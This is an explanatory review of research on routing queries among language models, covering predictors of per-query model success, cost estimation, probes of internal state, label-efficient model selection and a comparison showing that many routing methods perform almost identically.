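Zhuang and colleagues trained and tested EmbedLLM using the results of 112 open models on 36,054 questions from ten benchmarks. For questions held back from training, 74.1% of its predictions of whether a model would be right were correct, compared with 71.5% for nearest neighbours. Increasing the number of training questions from 5,000 to 29,000 raised the accuracy of both methods by less than a point. But in one comparison in *The Routing Plateau* (2026), nearest neighbours and clustering both had higher utility than EmbedLLM at every cost weight.

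Zhuang and colleagues also tested whether the vectors could predict models' scores on a benchmark left out of training, using 100 random splits of the models. For seven of the ten benchmarks, including MMLU, the predicted order had a statistically significant correlation with the real one in at least 93 splits. For GPQA, the correlation was significant in only ten splits, and training on the other benchmarks made predictions for GPQA worse. They suggest that success on easier questions doesn't carry over to very hard ones. Many of the 112 models were probably close to guessing on GPQA, which would leave little difference between their scores to predict.

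EmbedLLM has to be retrained each time a new model is added. Moslem and Kelleher describe a later system, ICL-Router, that builds a model's vector from its results on a small representative set of queries, so a new model only has to answer those queries.

### Item-response routers

Song and colleagues applied the ability-minus-difficulty formula, which Epoch AI uses for whole benchmarks, to single queries. Each model has 25 abilities, θ. Each query has a difficulty b and 25 weights, a, that set how much each ability matters. The predicted chance of success is

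P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·θ − b))),

where a·θ is the weighted sum of the abilities. The formula resembles EmbedLLM's, but the router computes a and b from the query's embedding and θ from a written profile of the model, which gives its developer, release date and main features.

Item response theory assumes that more ability never lowers the chance of success, which would make the numbers easy to interpret. The published equations don't enforce this, because the weights in *a* can be negative. Song and colleagues found sensible results in the few cases they checked. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 matched or beat the eight-billion one on all 25 abilities, and the estimated difficulty of two competition problems agreed with their official levels.

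Because the router takes a model's abilities from a written profile, it can make predictions for a model it has no results for. When Song and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, 67% of the predictions were correct, but always predicting success would do as well for a model that answers two-thirds of the questions correctly. A better measure is how often the router gives a higher probability to a query the model got right than to one it got wrong. It did so 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A written profile therefore helps predict how a model will do, but far less than a few results would.

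With 20 models in the pool and w = 0.2, the router picked the best model, counting both success and cost, for only 2.7% of queries, compared with 5% for random picks. This matters less than it seems, because many models tie or nearly tie on a typical query. Song and colleagues found that the router's pick was among the five best models for 48% of queries, compared with 25% for random picks.

### A leaderboard for every prompt

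Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a network that reads a prompt and outputs an Arena-style score for each of 130 models. They started from language models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs the scores, and trained them on up to 1.5 million Arena votes.

Like Avelar Menendez and colleagues' method, this one avoids splitting the votes into small groups. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts are about the database language SQL, and Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect about 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total. The network can use what it learned from other programming prompts, and averaging its output over 100 to 250 prompts from a category gave a ranking close to the one based on voters' own choices. The method assumes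 that, for any one prompt, a single order of the models explains the votes.

Ordinary votes show only which answer is better, so both could be useless. Arena also lets voters mark two answers as equally bad, and Frick and colleagues use these votes to give the scores a fixed zero. They imagine a bad model with a score of 0, and set the chance that a voter rejects both answers to

1 / (1 + e^A + e^B),

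where A and B are the two models' scores on the prompt. If both scores are 0, the chance is one in three. If both are 2, it is about 6%. A low score for every model therefore signals a prompt that none of them is likely to handle well.

In January 2025 Frick and colleagues entered four sizes of this router on Arena as if they were ordinary models. Each sent a prompt to whichever of 34 models had the highest predicted score. The best router scored 1389, and the best single model, Gemini-exp-1206, scored 1364. On the chess-style scale, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of votes. That probably overstates the advantage a little, because the best router was the second-smallest of the four, and Frick and colleagues attribute its lead over the larger ones to chance. Still, all four scored higher than Gemini. The largest also beat every single model in its pool on LiveBench, a set of 1,000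 questions with checkable answers, so what it learned from votes carried over to correctness.

### Why cost needs a prediction too

For routing on a budget, Frick and colleagues gave each model one fixed cost, its output price times its average answer length on Arena. Šakota and colleagues did much the same, but their models' answers averaged only seven or eight tokens, so the error from using a fixed cost can't have been large. The error can be large for open-ended requests. Suppose one model costs $2 per million output tokens and writes 5,000 tokens, most of them reasoning, while another costs $10 per million and writes 400. The first answer costs 1 cent and the second 0.4 cents, although the second model's price per token is five times as high.

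*CARROT* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) predicts both the length of each model's answer and its chance of being right. It uses either nearest neighbours or a small trained language model for both predictions, and converts the predicted length into dollars using the model's prices. *R2-Router* (2026) also lets a model's expected quality change with the amount the user is willing to spend on it. This fits Guedes de Souza and Panisson's finding that the best model depends on the token limit.

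Somerstep and colleagues predict accuracy and cost separately and combine the predictions only at the end. They prove that, for any weighting of the two, the best possible choice is the model with the best weighted combination of expected accuracy and expected cost. The same predictions therefore work for any budget, whereas Agrawal and Gupta need a new network for each trade-off.

They also worked out how quickly such a router can improve as its records grow. In the worst case, the error in its estimates shrinks in proportion to

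n^(−γ/(2γ + d)),

where n is the number of records, d is the number of dimensions in the embedding and γ measures how smoothly a model's results change between similar queries. With γ = 1 and d = 10, halving the error takes 2¹², or about 4,000, times as many records. Real queries are probably easier than the worst case, but a rate this slow would help to explain why Zhuang and colleagues gained so little from more data.

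### The early savings

These papers became known mostly for the money they appeared to save:

| Study | Headline result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Šakota and colleagues, 2023 | Same accuracy for 37% of the cost | OpenAI's text-davinci-002 for every query |
| Ong and colleagues, 2024 | Same quality with 3.66 times fewer calls to GPT-4 | Choosing between GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B at random |
| Somerstep and colleagues, 2025 | Same or better score on each benchmark for 30% of the cost | GPT-4o for every query |
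| Song and colleagues, 2025 | Three points more accurate for a thirtieth of the cost | GPT-4o for every query |
| Agrawal and Gupta, 2025 | 1.8 points less accurate for a twelfth of the cost | GPT-4 for every query |

These figures are out of date because the models and prices have changed. They also depend heavily on which model the router is compared with. Song and colleagues' router got 80.7% of its test questions right for $0.42, while GPT-4o got 77.5% right for $12.93. But DeepSeek-Chat, another model the router could choose, got 81% right on the training questions, which came from the same datasets, and its output price was one thirty-sixth of GPT-4o's. Using DeepSeek-Chat for every question would probably have matched the router's accuracy and saved most of the same money.

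The router's choices support this reading. It sent 80% of the hardest queries to DeepSeek-Chat and 99% of the easiest to a slightly cheaper Qwen model. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the bill only from $0.42 to $0.39. The large saving came from having a cheap, strong model in the pool, and prediction added little.

Ong and colleagues' 3.66 is a fairer measure of what prediction adds, because it compares their best router with random choice, which also saves money. On MT Bench, random choice had to send 49% of queries to GPT-4 to recover half the quality gap between Mixtral and GPT-4, which is 3.66 times the router's 13.4%. Recovering half the gap meant reaching 95% of GPT-4's score, but Mixtral alone must already have reached about 89%, so there wasn't much quality to lose. On school arithmetic and MMLU, where the gap was wider, the ratios were only 1.49 and 1.41.

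Savings also depend on the price gap between the models. If a router sends a share s of queries to the strong model, and that model costs r times as much as the weak one, the bill is s + (1 − s)/r of the cost of using the strong model for every query. GPT-4 cost about 100 times as much as Mixtral, so sending it 13.4% of queries reduces the bill to about 14% of the GPT-4-only cost. If GPT-4 had cost only five times as much as Mixtral, the bill would have been 31%.

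### Fine groups for models of similar strength

Routing is harder when the models are about equally good. *Scalable Prompt Routing via Fine-Grained Latent Task Discovery* (Zhang, Adeshina and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon Web Services, addresses this with very narrow task types. Its pool of 11 models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick.

One method uses a language model to describe the task in each of about 279,000 training prompts in one sentence. It links each prompt to the five with the most similar descriptions, then drops any link between prompts on which the models ranked very differently. A program that finds tightly connected groups in a network sorts the remaining prompts into 332 task types. Ordinary clustering compares only the text, but this method also requires linked prompts to have similar model rankings. One group contains formal mathematics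 problems, for which the method favours two Llama models, while for word problems it favours Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Another group consists of questions about telephone area codes.

For a new prompt, a classifier picks the task type, if one fits. The router then combines each model's typical quality score on that task type with a score predicted for the prompt itself. The typical score is steady but the same for every prompt of that type, while the predicted score can respond to details but is noisier. The router learned from the finer grades of a reward model, a program trained to rate answers as people would, because right-or-wrong marks would have produced too many ties among such strong models.

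The router averaged 79.9 over ten benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best single model, averaged 79.6. This lead is too small to mean much. One coding benchmark apparently had only 19 test questions, since all its scores are multiples of 1/19, and the router got 13 right to Claude's 12. That one question adds about half a point to the router's average, which is more than its whole lead. A task table with ten broad categories scored 79.5, so the 332 narrow types added little accuracy.

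The evidence on cost is better. The router matched or beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the reward model's grades at less than half the cost. It spread its choices widely, sending 28% of prompts to Claude and 27% to DeepSeek-R1. These grades may overstate the router's quality, because it was trained using the same reward model.

Producing the records takes a lot of computation. All 11 models had to answer every training prompt, about three million answers in total, and a new model would have to answer roughly 279,000 prompts to have an equally complete record.

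## Other sources for an estimate: internal state, small samples and generated tests

The predictors in the previous section need a results table that covers both the models and the kind of query in question. Often there isn't one. A developer may have released a model last week, or an office may want help with work that no benchmark covers. The direct remedy is to have every candidate answer a few hundred real queries and pay people for labels, meaning correct answers or marks. Each of these methods avoids part of that expense:

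| Method | What it saves | What it still costs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting from a model's internal state | Answers at the moment of choice | The model reads every prompt, and training needs thousands of its marked answers |
| Testing a new model on a small stored set | Most of the new model's answers | Labels for the stored queries, which must resemble future ones |
| Transfer from existing benchmarks | Answers and labels for the new task | Poor predictions when the task is unlike the benchmarks |
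| Choosing which queries to label | Labels | Every model answers every query |
| Agreement among models | Labels | Every model answers the practice questions |
| Generated tests with judge models | Labels and the collection of questions | Every model's answers, plus several marks for each |
| Rating demands and abilities | Answers and labels for the new task | One long test per model, and a language model to rate the queries |

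### Reading a model's internal state

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a step called prefilling, and then writes its answer one token at a time. Prefilling gives each token a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, and the last token's hidden state depends on the entire prompt. A probe is a small classifier that uses hidden states to predict whether the answer will be right. Using a probe avoids writing the answer, which is usually the slow part, but the model still has to process the prompt.

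A language model is trained to continue text, so its last hidden state is not ideal for judging difficulty. *IntroLM* therefore adds an extra token after the prompt and trains a small set of additional weights, less than 1% of the model's size, that affect only that token. The model does not use this token when it writes, so its answers stay the same.

The figures below for Qwen3-8B are AUCs, meaning how often a predictor scores a query the model got right above one it got wrong (0.5 is guessing):

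| Predictor | General questions | HotpotQA | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntroLM | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| Simple probe on the last prompt token | 0.871 | 0.810 | not reported |
| Separate text classifier (435 million parameters) | 0.758 | 0.718 | 0.863 |
| Learned vectors for queries | 0.692 | 0.521 | 0.761 |

Most of the improvement on general questions comes from using the model's own state at all, since even the simple probe does far better than the separate classifier. IntroLM's extra token helps more on HotpotQA, where each question comes with long reference passages. HotpotQA prompts average about 1,500 tokens, and the separate classifier accepts only 512.

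The general questions, for both training and testing, come from MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. Some of the 0.891 may therefore come from recognising the source, as with Šakota and colleagues' classifier. HotpotQA is a single source, so its 0.863 is better evidence. But Qwen3-8B failed on only 14% of those questions, and rare failures are hard to pick out. Averaged over strict and lenient thresholds, only 47% of the questions IntroLM flagged as likely failures were failures.

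That was still enough to improve routing between Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B. At the same reliability, a router using IntroLM called the larger model an average of 30% less often on general questions than one using a separate classifier, and 41% less often on HotpotQA. Reliability here counts every answer from the larger model as correct, so it measures how well the router spots the small model's failures, not the accuracy a user would get. The average time savings were smaller, at 15% and 18% respectively, because the small model reads every prompt and the larger one has to read the prompts passed to it again.

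The method suits a choice between two models run on one's own hardware. Providers of closed models don't usually release hidden states, and processing each prompt with ten candidate models would waste computation. One model could process the prompt for all of them, with a separate classifier for each candidate, but *IntroLM* reports only preliminary results for that.

### Why mathematics is harder to forecast

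IntroLM's results cover school arithmetic but include no separate score for it. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, says that earlier probes that used only the question beat chance on trivia but struggled with mathematics. David therefore applied a probe after the model had generated four tokens of reasoning. The probe's AUC for Qwen3-8B was 0.84 on 1,500 competition problems, half easy and half hard.

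Difficulty accounts for much of the probe's overall AUC. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor using only the difficulty label would have an AUC of about 0.77. Within each group, the probe's AUC was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, so it captured some information beyond the difficulty label, but less than its overall AUC suggests.

David's limit of 512 tokens per answer is a further problem. About 620 of the 1,500 answers were wrong and 566 reached the limit, so many failures may have been unfinished answers. The probe may have learned partly to recognise problems that need long solutions. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), a small model got 60.6% of school arithmetic problems right with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of its readable answers were right.

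Kirin also tested whether a probe detects more than a question's difficulty. On a synthetic logic task, a probe applied to the first 48 tokens of reasoning had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. But on 1,164 further questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe. The probe still scored a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question 74% of the time, though on only 73 pairs.

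That last ability doesn't help before the model answers, because its hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same each time it gets the same question. A probe at that point can only estimate how hard the question is for that model. This estimate is useful for deciding whether a small model is likely to answer well enough. It helps less in choosing between two models of similar strength, unless they tend to fail on different questions.

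### A new model

A newly released model has no results on past queries. The cheapest way to get some is to run it on a small stored set of questions with known answers, then describe the model by which questions it gets right and wrong. *Generalising LLM Routing using Past Performance Retrieval* (Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and Gourru, 2026) describes a method by Jitkrittum and colleagues that represents each model by its average score in every cluster of past queries, so the router needs no retraining when a model is added.

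ContextualRouter finds the stored queries most similar to a new one, and a small network predicts each model's score from that model's results on those neighbours. The network handles one model at a time, so models can be added or removed freely. In the reported test, half the candidate models could be added later without loss, and 53 stored queries, 1% of the available records, worked as well as 535. Jitkrittum and colleagues' method, which uses clusters instead of neighbours, did worse with so few queries, probably because the clusters became tiny. A plain average of each model's results on the neighbours did as well as the network.

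The result with 53 queries is less impressive than it sounds, because the plain average used 40 neighbours, three-quarters of the stored set. The router must therefore have behaved much like the best single model. If 535 queries gave no better result, choosing a model for each query probably helped little on that dataset.

A sample of 53 questions is also too small to rank a new model against the leading ones. A model with a true accuracy of 70% will usually score between 58% and 82% on such a sample. So 53 questions are enough to rule out a weak model, but finding out whether a new model beats the current favourite by three percentage points takes many more.

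### A new task

In *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets*, Shnitzer, Ou and colleagues (2023) asked whether results on existing benchmarks could help to choose a model for a task that none of them covers. They held out each of 29 datasets in turn, trained nearest-neighbour predictors on the other 28, and used them to pick one of 18 open models for the held-out dataset.

The predictors were poor on unfamiliar tasks. They judged correctly whether a model would be right only 59% of the time, and choosing models directly from their predictions did worse than using the best single model, Llama 2 70B, for everything. Shnitzer and colleagues therefore corrected each prediction for its own unreliability:

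estimated accuracy = s × p + (1 − s)(1 − p).

Here s is the share of the new queries that the predictor expects the model to get right, and p is the chance that the predictor is right on this task. If s is 80% and p is 90%, the model's estimated accuracy is 74%. If p is only 59%, the estimate falls to about 55%. The method estimated p from how far the new task was from the known ones, and kept Llama 2 70B unless another model had more than a 60% chance of beating it.

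The method raised average accuracy to 69.4%, from 68.8% for Llama 2 70B. Picking the best model for each dataset in hindsight would have given 77.3%, so the method closed about 7% of the gap. The models it chose averaged 50 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, which saved some computing. With the true value of p, accuracy would have been 73.5%, so a good part of the remaining gap came from not knowing when to trust the predictors.

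A few labelled examples from the new dataset helped more than a better formula. Adding 5% of the dataset's labelled examples, capped at 50, raised the predictors' accuracy from 59% to 65% and led to noticeably better model choices. With 2 to 40 labelled examples, choosing among models of up to 13 billion parameters performed as well as Llama 2 70B. Predictions were also much better when the new task was close to one of the benchmarks.

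### Choosing which queries to label

If a few labels are worth buying, it makes sense to buy the informative ones. A query that every model answers identically cannot separate them, whatever the correct answer is. Select-LLM, a method from Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, starts with equal probabilities that each model is the best. It then asks for a label on the query q with the lowest value of

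Σⱼ Σₖ PⱼPₖ s(j, k),

where Pⱼ is the current probability that model j is the best and s(j, k) is the similarity of the answers that models j and k gave to q. The sum is low when the likely winners disagree.

Suppose there are three models, and similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. A query has a value of 1 if all three models agree, 0.56 if two agree, and 0.33 if all three differ. The method asks a person to label the query with the lowest value, which here is one where all three differ. It then multiplies each model's probability by e^(s/τ), where s is the similarity between that model's answer and the correct one, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With τ = 1, the model that matched the label rises from 33% to 58%, and the others fall to 21% each. A smaller τ makes each label change the probabilities more.

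Durmazkeser and colleagues tested their method in simulation on 23 datasets, using existing answers from 156 models. To find the best model reliably, it needed between 14.9% and 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative. The reduction was largest on one measure of news summaries and smallest on Russian-to-English translation.

Stopping early can be risky, however. On GSM8K, at the point where the method found the best model in 70% of trials, in one trial in twenty it chose a model that scored at least 14.4% below the best. Labelling queries at random reduced that gap to 2.4% at the same point. Across all datasets the method usually had the smallest such losses, but someone with a very small labelling budget might do better with a random sample.

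The method does not reduce the number of answers the models must generate, because it has to compare all of them before choosing a query. It also assumes that the labels are correct, and Durmazkeser and colleagues did not test it on human preferences or marks from a judge model.

### Agreement in place of labels

When several models answer a question with fixed options, the majority is often right. *Routing with Generated Data* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CASCAL, a method that uses this agreement instead of known correct answers. It scores each model's answer by adding up the confidence of every model that gave that answer, then groups similar questions and ranks the models within each group. CASCAL doesn't need real questions, because another language model can write them from a short description of the task.

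Niu and colleagues compared CASCAL with routers that learn from generated questions and answers, including their version of Agrawal and Gupta's router. When a weak 7.8-billion-parameter model wrote the questions and answers, that router got 41.0% of real test questions right with a pool of six small models, and CASCAL got 45.3%. The problem was the weak model's answers. On questions it had written itself in the style of MMLU-Pro, only 65.6% of its answers matched those of a much stronger model.

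Some of CASCAL's advantage comes from normally running three models on each query and taking a vote. With a pool of six larger models, the vote scored 61.1%, CASCAL with one model per query scored 57.7%, and Agrawal and Gupta's router scored 57.1%. With real questions and real labels, Agrawal and Gupta's router reached 65.6%, ahead of CASCAL's 63.6%. Agreement between models is therefore a reasonable substitute when labels are bad or missing, but good labels are better.

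Generated questions also have trouble separating strong models. Niu and colleagues ranked the models on generated and on real questions and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated ones:

| Model that wrote the questions | Six small models | Six larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.84 | 0.03 |
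| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 0.74 | −0.14 |

They suggest that the larger models find most of the generated questions easy, which leaves little to rank them by. The top two places were more stable than the rest, so routing still worked to some degree. They also generated 20,000 questions and kept only those on which the two strongest models and at most two others gave the majority answer. This filtering raised the voting version's score from 61.2% to 62.3%.

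A more basic weakness of agreement is that it rewards a model for being typical. If only one model gets a hard question right, its score goes down, although a user would want that model for such questions. When most of the pool shares a mistake, the mistake counts as the correct answer. Tariq and Guinan found that GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash do share mistakes.

### Generated tests and judge models

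Agreement needs answers that match exactly, so it can't be used for summaries, explanations or legal advice. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) presents a system for such tasks, in which a model writes test questions and a marking scheme from a one-line description. The candidates answer the questions, and a panel of judge models from different developers scores the answers.

Fresh questions have a clear advantage over a public benchmark because no model can have seen them in training. Apartsin and Aperstein trained a tiny model to memorise 200 public science questions. It beat GPT-4o mini on those questions, 100% to 84.5%, but lost on new questions of the same kind, 74% to 81%.

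They also used the system to test whether one ranking serves every domain. It generated 25 questions in each of four domains, and three judges marked the answers of six models. These are the resulting orders, from best to worst:

| Domain | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | GPT-4o mini | Gemini Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
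| Code explanation | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemini Flash | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Legal analysis | Gemini Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Maths word problems | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
| All four together | Gemini Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |

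Gemini Flash ranked first overall but in only one of the four domains. Apartsin and Aperstein conclude that a general leaderboard misdirects most users. That is too strong, because Gemini Flash never ranked below third, and someone who used it for everything might have lost very little. The table is better evidence against using GPT-4o mini for mathematics, where it fell to fifth.

Twenty-five questions are also too few to rank the models reliably. When Apartsin and Aperstein resampled the questions, GPT-4o mini kept its lead in code explanation only 60% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is last in the table, narrowly beat GPT-4o mini, by 0.873 to 0.864, on a separate set of 40 clinical questions that the same system generated. Some of the changes in ranking between domains are therefore probably due to the small number of questions in each test.

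### How far to trust the judges

The three winners came from the same three companies as the judges, so the judges could have favoured their own companies' models. Apartsin and Aperstein checked for favouritism in GPT-4o mini, which was both judge and candidate in three other tests. On a scale of 0 to 1, it scored itself 0.04 higher than the other judges did in clinical reasoning and 0.04 lower in the other two. The system can also leave out any judge that shares a developer with the model it is marking, and doing so did not change the rankings the researchers checked.

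Judges are reliable where a correct answer exists. On multiple-choice science questions, the panel's accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.86 with real correctness, and the panel ranked three models in the right order. On summaries, the panel's scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with BERTScore, no better than a single GPT-4o judge's. BERTScore automatically compares a summary with a reference summary and is itself only a rough guide to quality, so the low correlation could be due to the judges or to BERTScore. Legal analysis and clinical reasoning had no reference, so it is unknown how good the judges were at the tasks where a user would most need them.

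Weighting judges by how well they agree with the rest of the panel can limit the influence of some bad ones. When Apartsin and Aperstein added six judges that scored at random to four ordinary ones, this weighting kept the correlation with the references at 0.25, while a plain average let it fall to 0.16. But when they added five judges with the same systematic error to the four ordinary ones, those five formed the majority and the ranking was reversed. CASCAL has the same weakness. Using judges from several developers makes shared errors less likely but does not rule them out. A person can check whether the panel's judgement holds for a particular task by marking 20 or 30 of the answers.

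### Comparing what a task demands with what a model can do

Another way to handle a new task is to describe it on scales that apply to every task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a system of 18 such scales, most of them for kinds of reasoning, attention and knowledge. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has written descriptions for levels up to "5 or above". A classic test of whether someone understands that another person holds a false belief might be level 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

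Some scales cover other things that make a question hard or easy. An exercise with ten simple additions needs no more mathematical ability than a single addition, but it gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so it rates higher for volume. Another scale measures how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. A rating outside the 18 scales covers how hard the answer is to guess.

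A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales. To measure a new model's abilities, Zhou and colleagues run it on these questions and find how its success rate falls as each demand rises. Suppose a model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would predict failure, because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. Unlike a nearest-neighbour estimate, this prediction comes with a reason. For better accuracy, they train a small predictor for each model, using a question's demand levels as input.

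For 15 models, the ADeLe Team reports that these predictors had an average AUC of 0.82 (range 0.78 to 0.88) on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 (range 0.73 to 0.85) on tasks left out of training. The small drop is the most useful result, because Shnitzer and colleagues' predictors did badly on unfamiliar tasks. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since they used different models, questions and measures. But Zhou and colleagues also found that their ratings beat predictors based on embeddings, especially on new tasks.

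A high AUC for each model does not guarantee a good choice between models. Each question makes the same demands on every candidate, so models with similar abilities get similar predictions, and the method will mostly separate easy questions from hard ones. It should help more when the models are strong in different abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while training a model to reason at length improves its quantitative and logical reasoning and, to their surprise, its understanding of people's minds. This would favour a small reasoning model over a larger one without that training on tasks that demand reasoning but little knowledge.

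Fixed scales have the advantage that a model's ability levels do not depend on which other models have been tested. The factors found by factor analysis do depend on this, because an ability that every model in the sample shares produces no differences between them, so the analysis cannot detect it. The same ratings can also be used to examine benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks contain few questions that demand what they claim to test, and many that demand something else. A benchmark's name is therefore an unreliable basis for choosing it as a stand-in for a new task.

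Having a language model rate a short question on 18 scales could cost more than getting an answer from a cheap model. The method makes more sense for choosing a model for a whole task, based on a sample of its queries. Its published results also cover models from before March 2025, of which OpenAI's o1 was among the strongest. Although the scales have no upper limit, the difficulty of the test questions does. If a current model gets nearly all of them right, there are few failures to estimate its limits from, so harder questions would have to be added first.

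## Predictors compared under the same conditions

Most of the predictors described so far beat the methods they were compared with in the papers that introduced them. But each paper used its own model pool, queries and competing methods, and *Who Routes the Router* warns that narrow task mixes and unbalanced model pools can make such results misleading. In a fair comparison, every method is trained on the same records and tested on the same queries with the same model pool.

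### One test for 21 methods

*The Routing Plateau* compares 21 methods under the same conditions on five results tables, with pools of 9 to 112 models. For each method, the researchers tried six embedding models (programs that turn text into embeddings) and up to 15 designs with each, then kept the design that did best on separate validation queries. The table in this section gives accuracy for some of the 21 methods, ignoring cost and averaged over the embedding models. EmbedLLM is the name of both a method and the 112-model results table that came with it.

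| Method | RouterBench | EmbedLLM table | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zooter | 80.38% | 67.51% | 77.01% |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.39% | 67.16% | 76.95% |
| EquiRouter | 80.36% | 67.08% | 76.79% |
| Clustering (k-means) | 80.35% | 66.67% | 76.78% |
| CARROT | 80.30% | 66.98% | 76.68% |
| Prompt-to-Leaderboard | 80.31% | 66.38% | 76.50% |
| EmbedLLM | 80.32% | 66.05% | 76.38% |
| IRT-Router | 77.49% | 52.06% | 72.37% |

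The top five methods were only 0.22 points apart on average, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference among the leaders on any benchmark. Plain nearest neighbours came second overall. The researchers write that it was in the top two on every benchmark, but it came third on one in their results, 0.02 points behind two methods that tied for first. They also cite a 2025 paper in which Yang Li had already argued that a well-tuned nearest-neighbour router matches the best of the trained routers.

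Some methods scored well below the plateau. IRT-Router's average was low partly because it is sensitive to the choice of embedding model. On RouterBench it scored about 80.3% with five of the six embedding models and 63.6% with the sixth.

The more elaborate methods did not gain an advantage when cost was included either. On the researchers' own nine-model benchmark, Nine-by-30k, the leading methods scored almost the same at every cost weight. On RouterBench, with a weight of 0.7 on cost, nearest neighbours and clustering reached a utility of about 0.17, and no other method got above 0.15.

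### The gain over the best single model

The best configuration on each benchmark still trailed the oracle by 10.6 to 29.4 points. The gain over the best single model matters more when deciding whether to use a router, and it varied widely between pools.

On RouterBench, several versions of different routers scored exactly 80.27%, as routers do when they send every query to the same model. This is almost certainly the best single model's score, and it fits the gap of 11.4 points that the researchers report between that model and the oracle. The same reasoning gives approximate figures for two other benchmarks:

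| Results table | Models in pool | Best single model | Best method | Oracle | Share of oracle gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.3% | 80.4% | 91.7% | 1% |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 67.3% | 68.4% | 82.7% | 7% |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | about 60.5% | 67.5% | about 98% | about 19% |

RouterBench's pool includes GPT-4 and much weaker models such as Llama 2 70B, so GPT-4 is the best guess for nearly every kind of query and a router can do little better than always choosing it. The EmbedLLM pool has no such leader, so knowing the kind of query raises the score by about seven points. The oracle score for the EmbedLLM pool is less meaningful, because with 112 models some will get a multiple-choice question right by guessing.

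A paper can therefore report a large or negligible gain from the same method, depending on the pool. The leading methods differ by only 0.22 points, far less than the difference between pools.

### Why the methods end up level

The researchers' explanation is that routers learn which models are strong overall but little about which model will succeed on a particular query. Their main evidence comes from hard queries, which only a few models answer correctly. On Nine-by-30k, these were the 14% of queries that at most three of the nine models answered correctly, and they accounted for 65% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. Across the five benchmarks, hard queries accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap.

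Nearest neighbours chose a correct model for 34% of the hard queries on Nine-by-30k. At most three of the nine models were right on any of these queries, so picking at random would have succeeded up to a third of the time. The records of similar queries therefore helped very little. The trained routers did no better. They chose models in nearly the same proportions for hard queries as for all queries, and mostly chose the model with the best average, although the models that got the hard queries right were spread much more evenly across the pool.

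Routers with the same accuracy can choose different models. On CARROT/SPROUT, a table built by Somerstep and colleagues, pairs of routers disagreed on between 16% and 70% of queries. In a typical pair, exactly one of the two was right on only 9.6% of those disagreements, and one router's net advantage was 0.5 points. So if two routers disagreed on 2,000 queries, the better router alone would be right on about 100 and the other alone on about 90. On the rest, both chosen models would be right or both wrong.

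This is good evidence that the 21 methods share a limit, but it doesn't show whether the limit comes from the methods or from the queries. The text of a question may contain no more information about which model will answer it correctly. Run-to-run variation explains little of the gap, which shrank by only about one point on Nine-by-30k when the researchers used the majority of ten answers for scoring.

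Scoring may explain some of the oracle gap, which was 15.6 points on reading comprehension and general question answering and 6.5 points on the 128 mathematics problems. Reading comprehension and general question answering make up about two-thirds of the test queries in Nine-by-30k, and many of their datasets award marks for matching the words of a reference answer. A model can lose marks by phrasing a correct answer differently, which would be very hard to predict from the question. The test had only 16 coding queries, too few to show whether routers do better on code.

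### Thirteen times as much training data

More records might reveal finer patterns, so the researchers raised the training set from 23,027 queries to 302,371, with marks for all nine models on each. They also tried a larger embedding model, and fine-tuning, which adjusts the embedding model itself to the routing task instead of leaving it fixed. They applied these changes to eight trained routers:

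| Change | Average accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.14% | |
| Larger embedding model | 68.27% | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.56% | 0.42 |
| More data | 68.61% | 0.47 |
| More data and fine-tuning | 69.33% | 1.19 |
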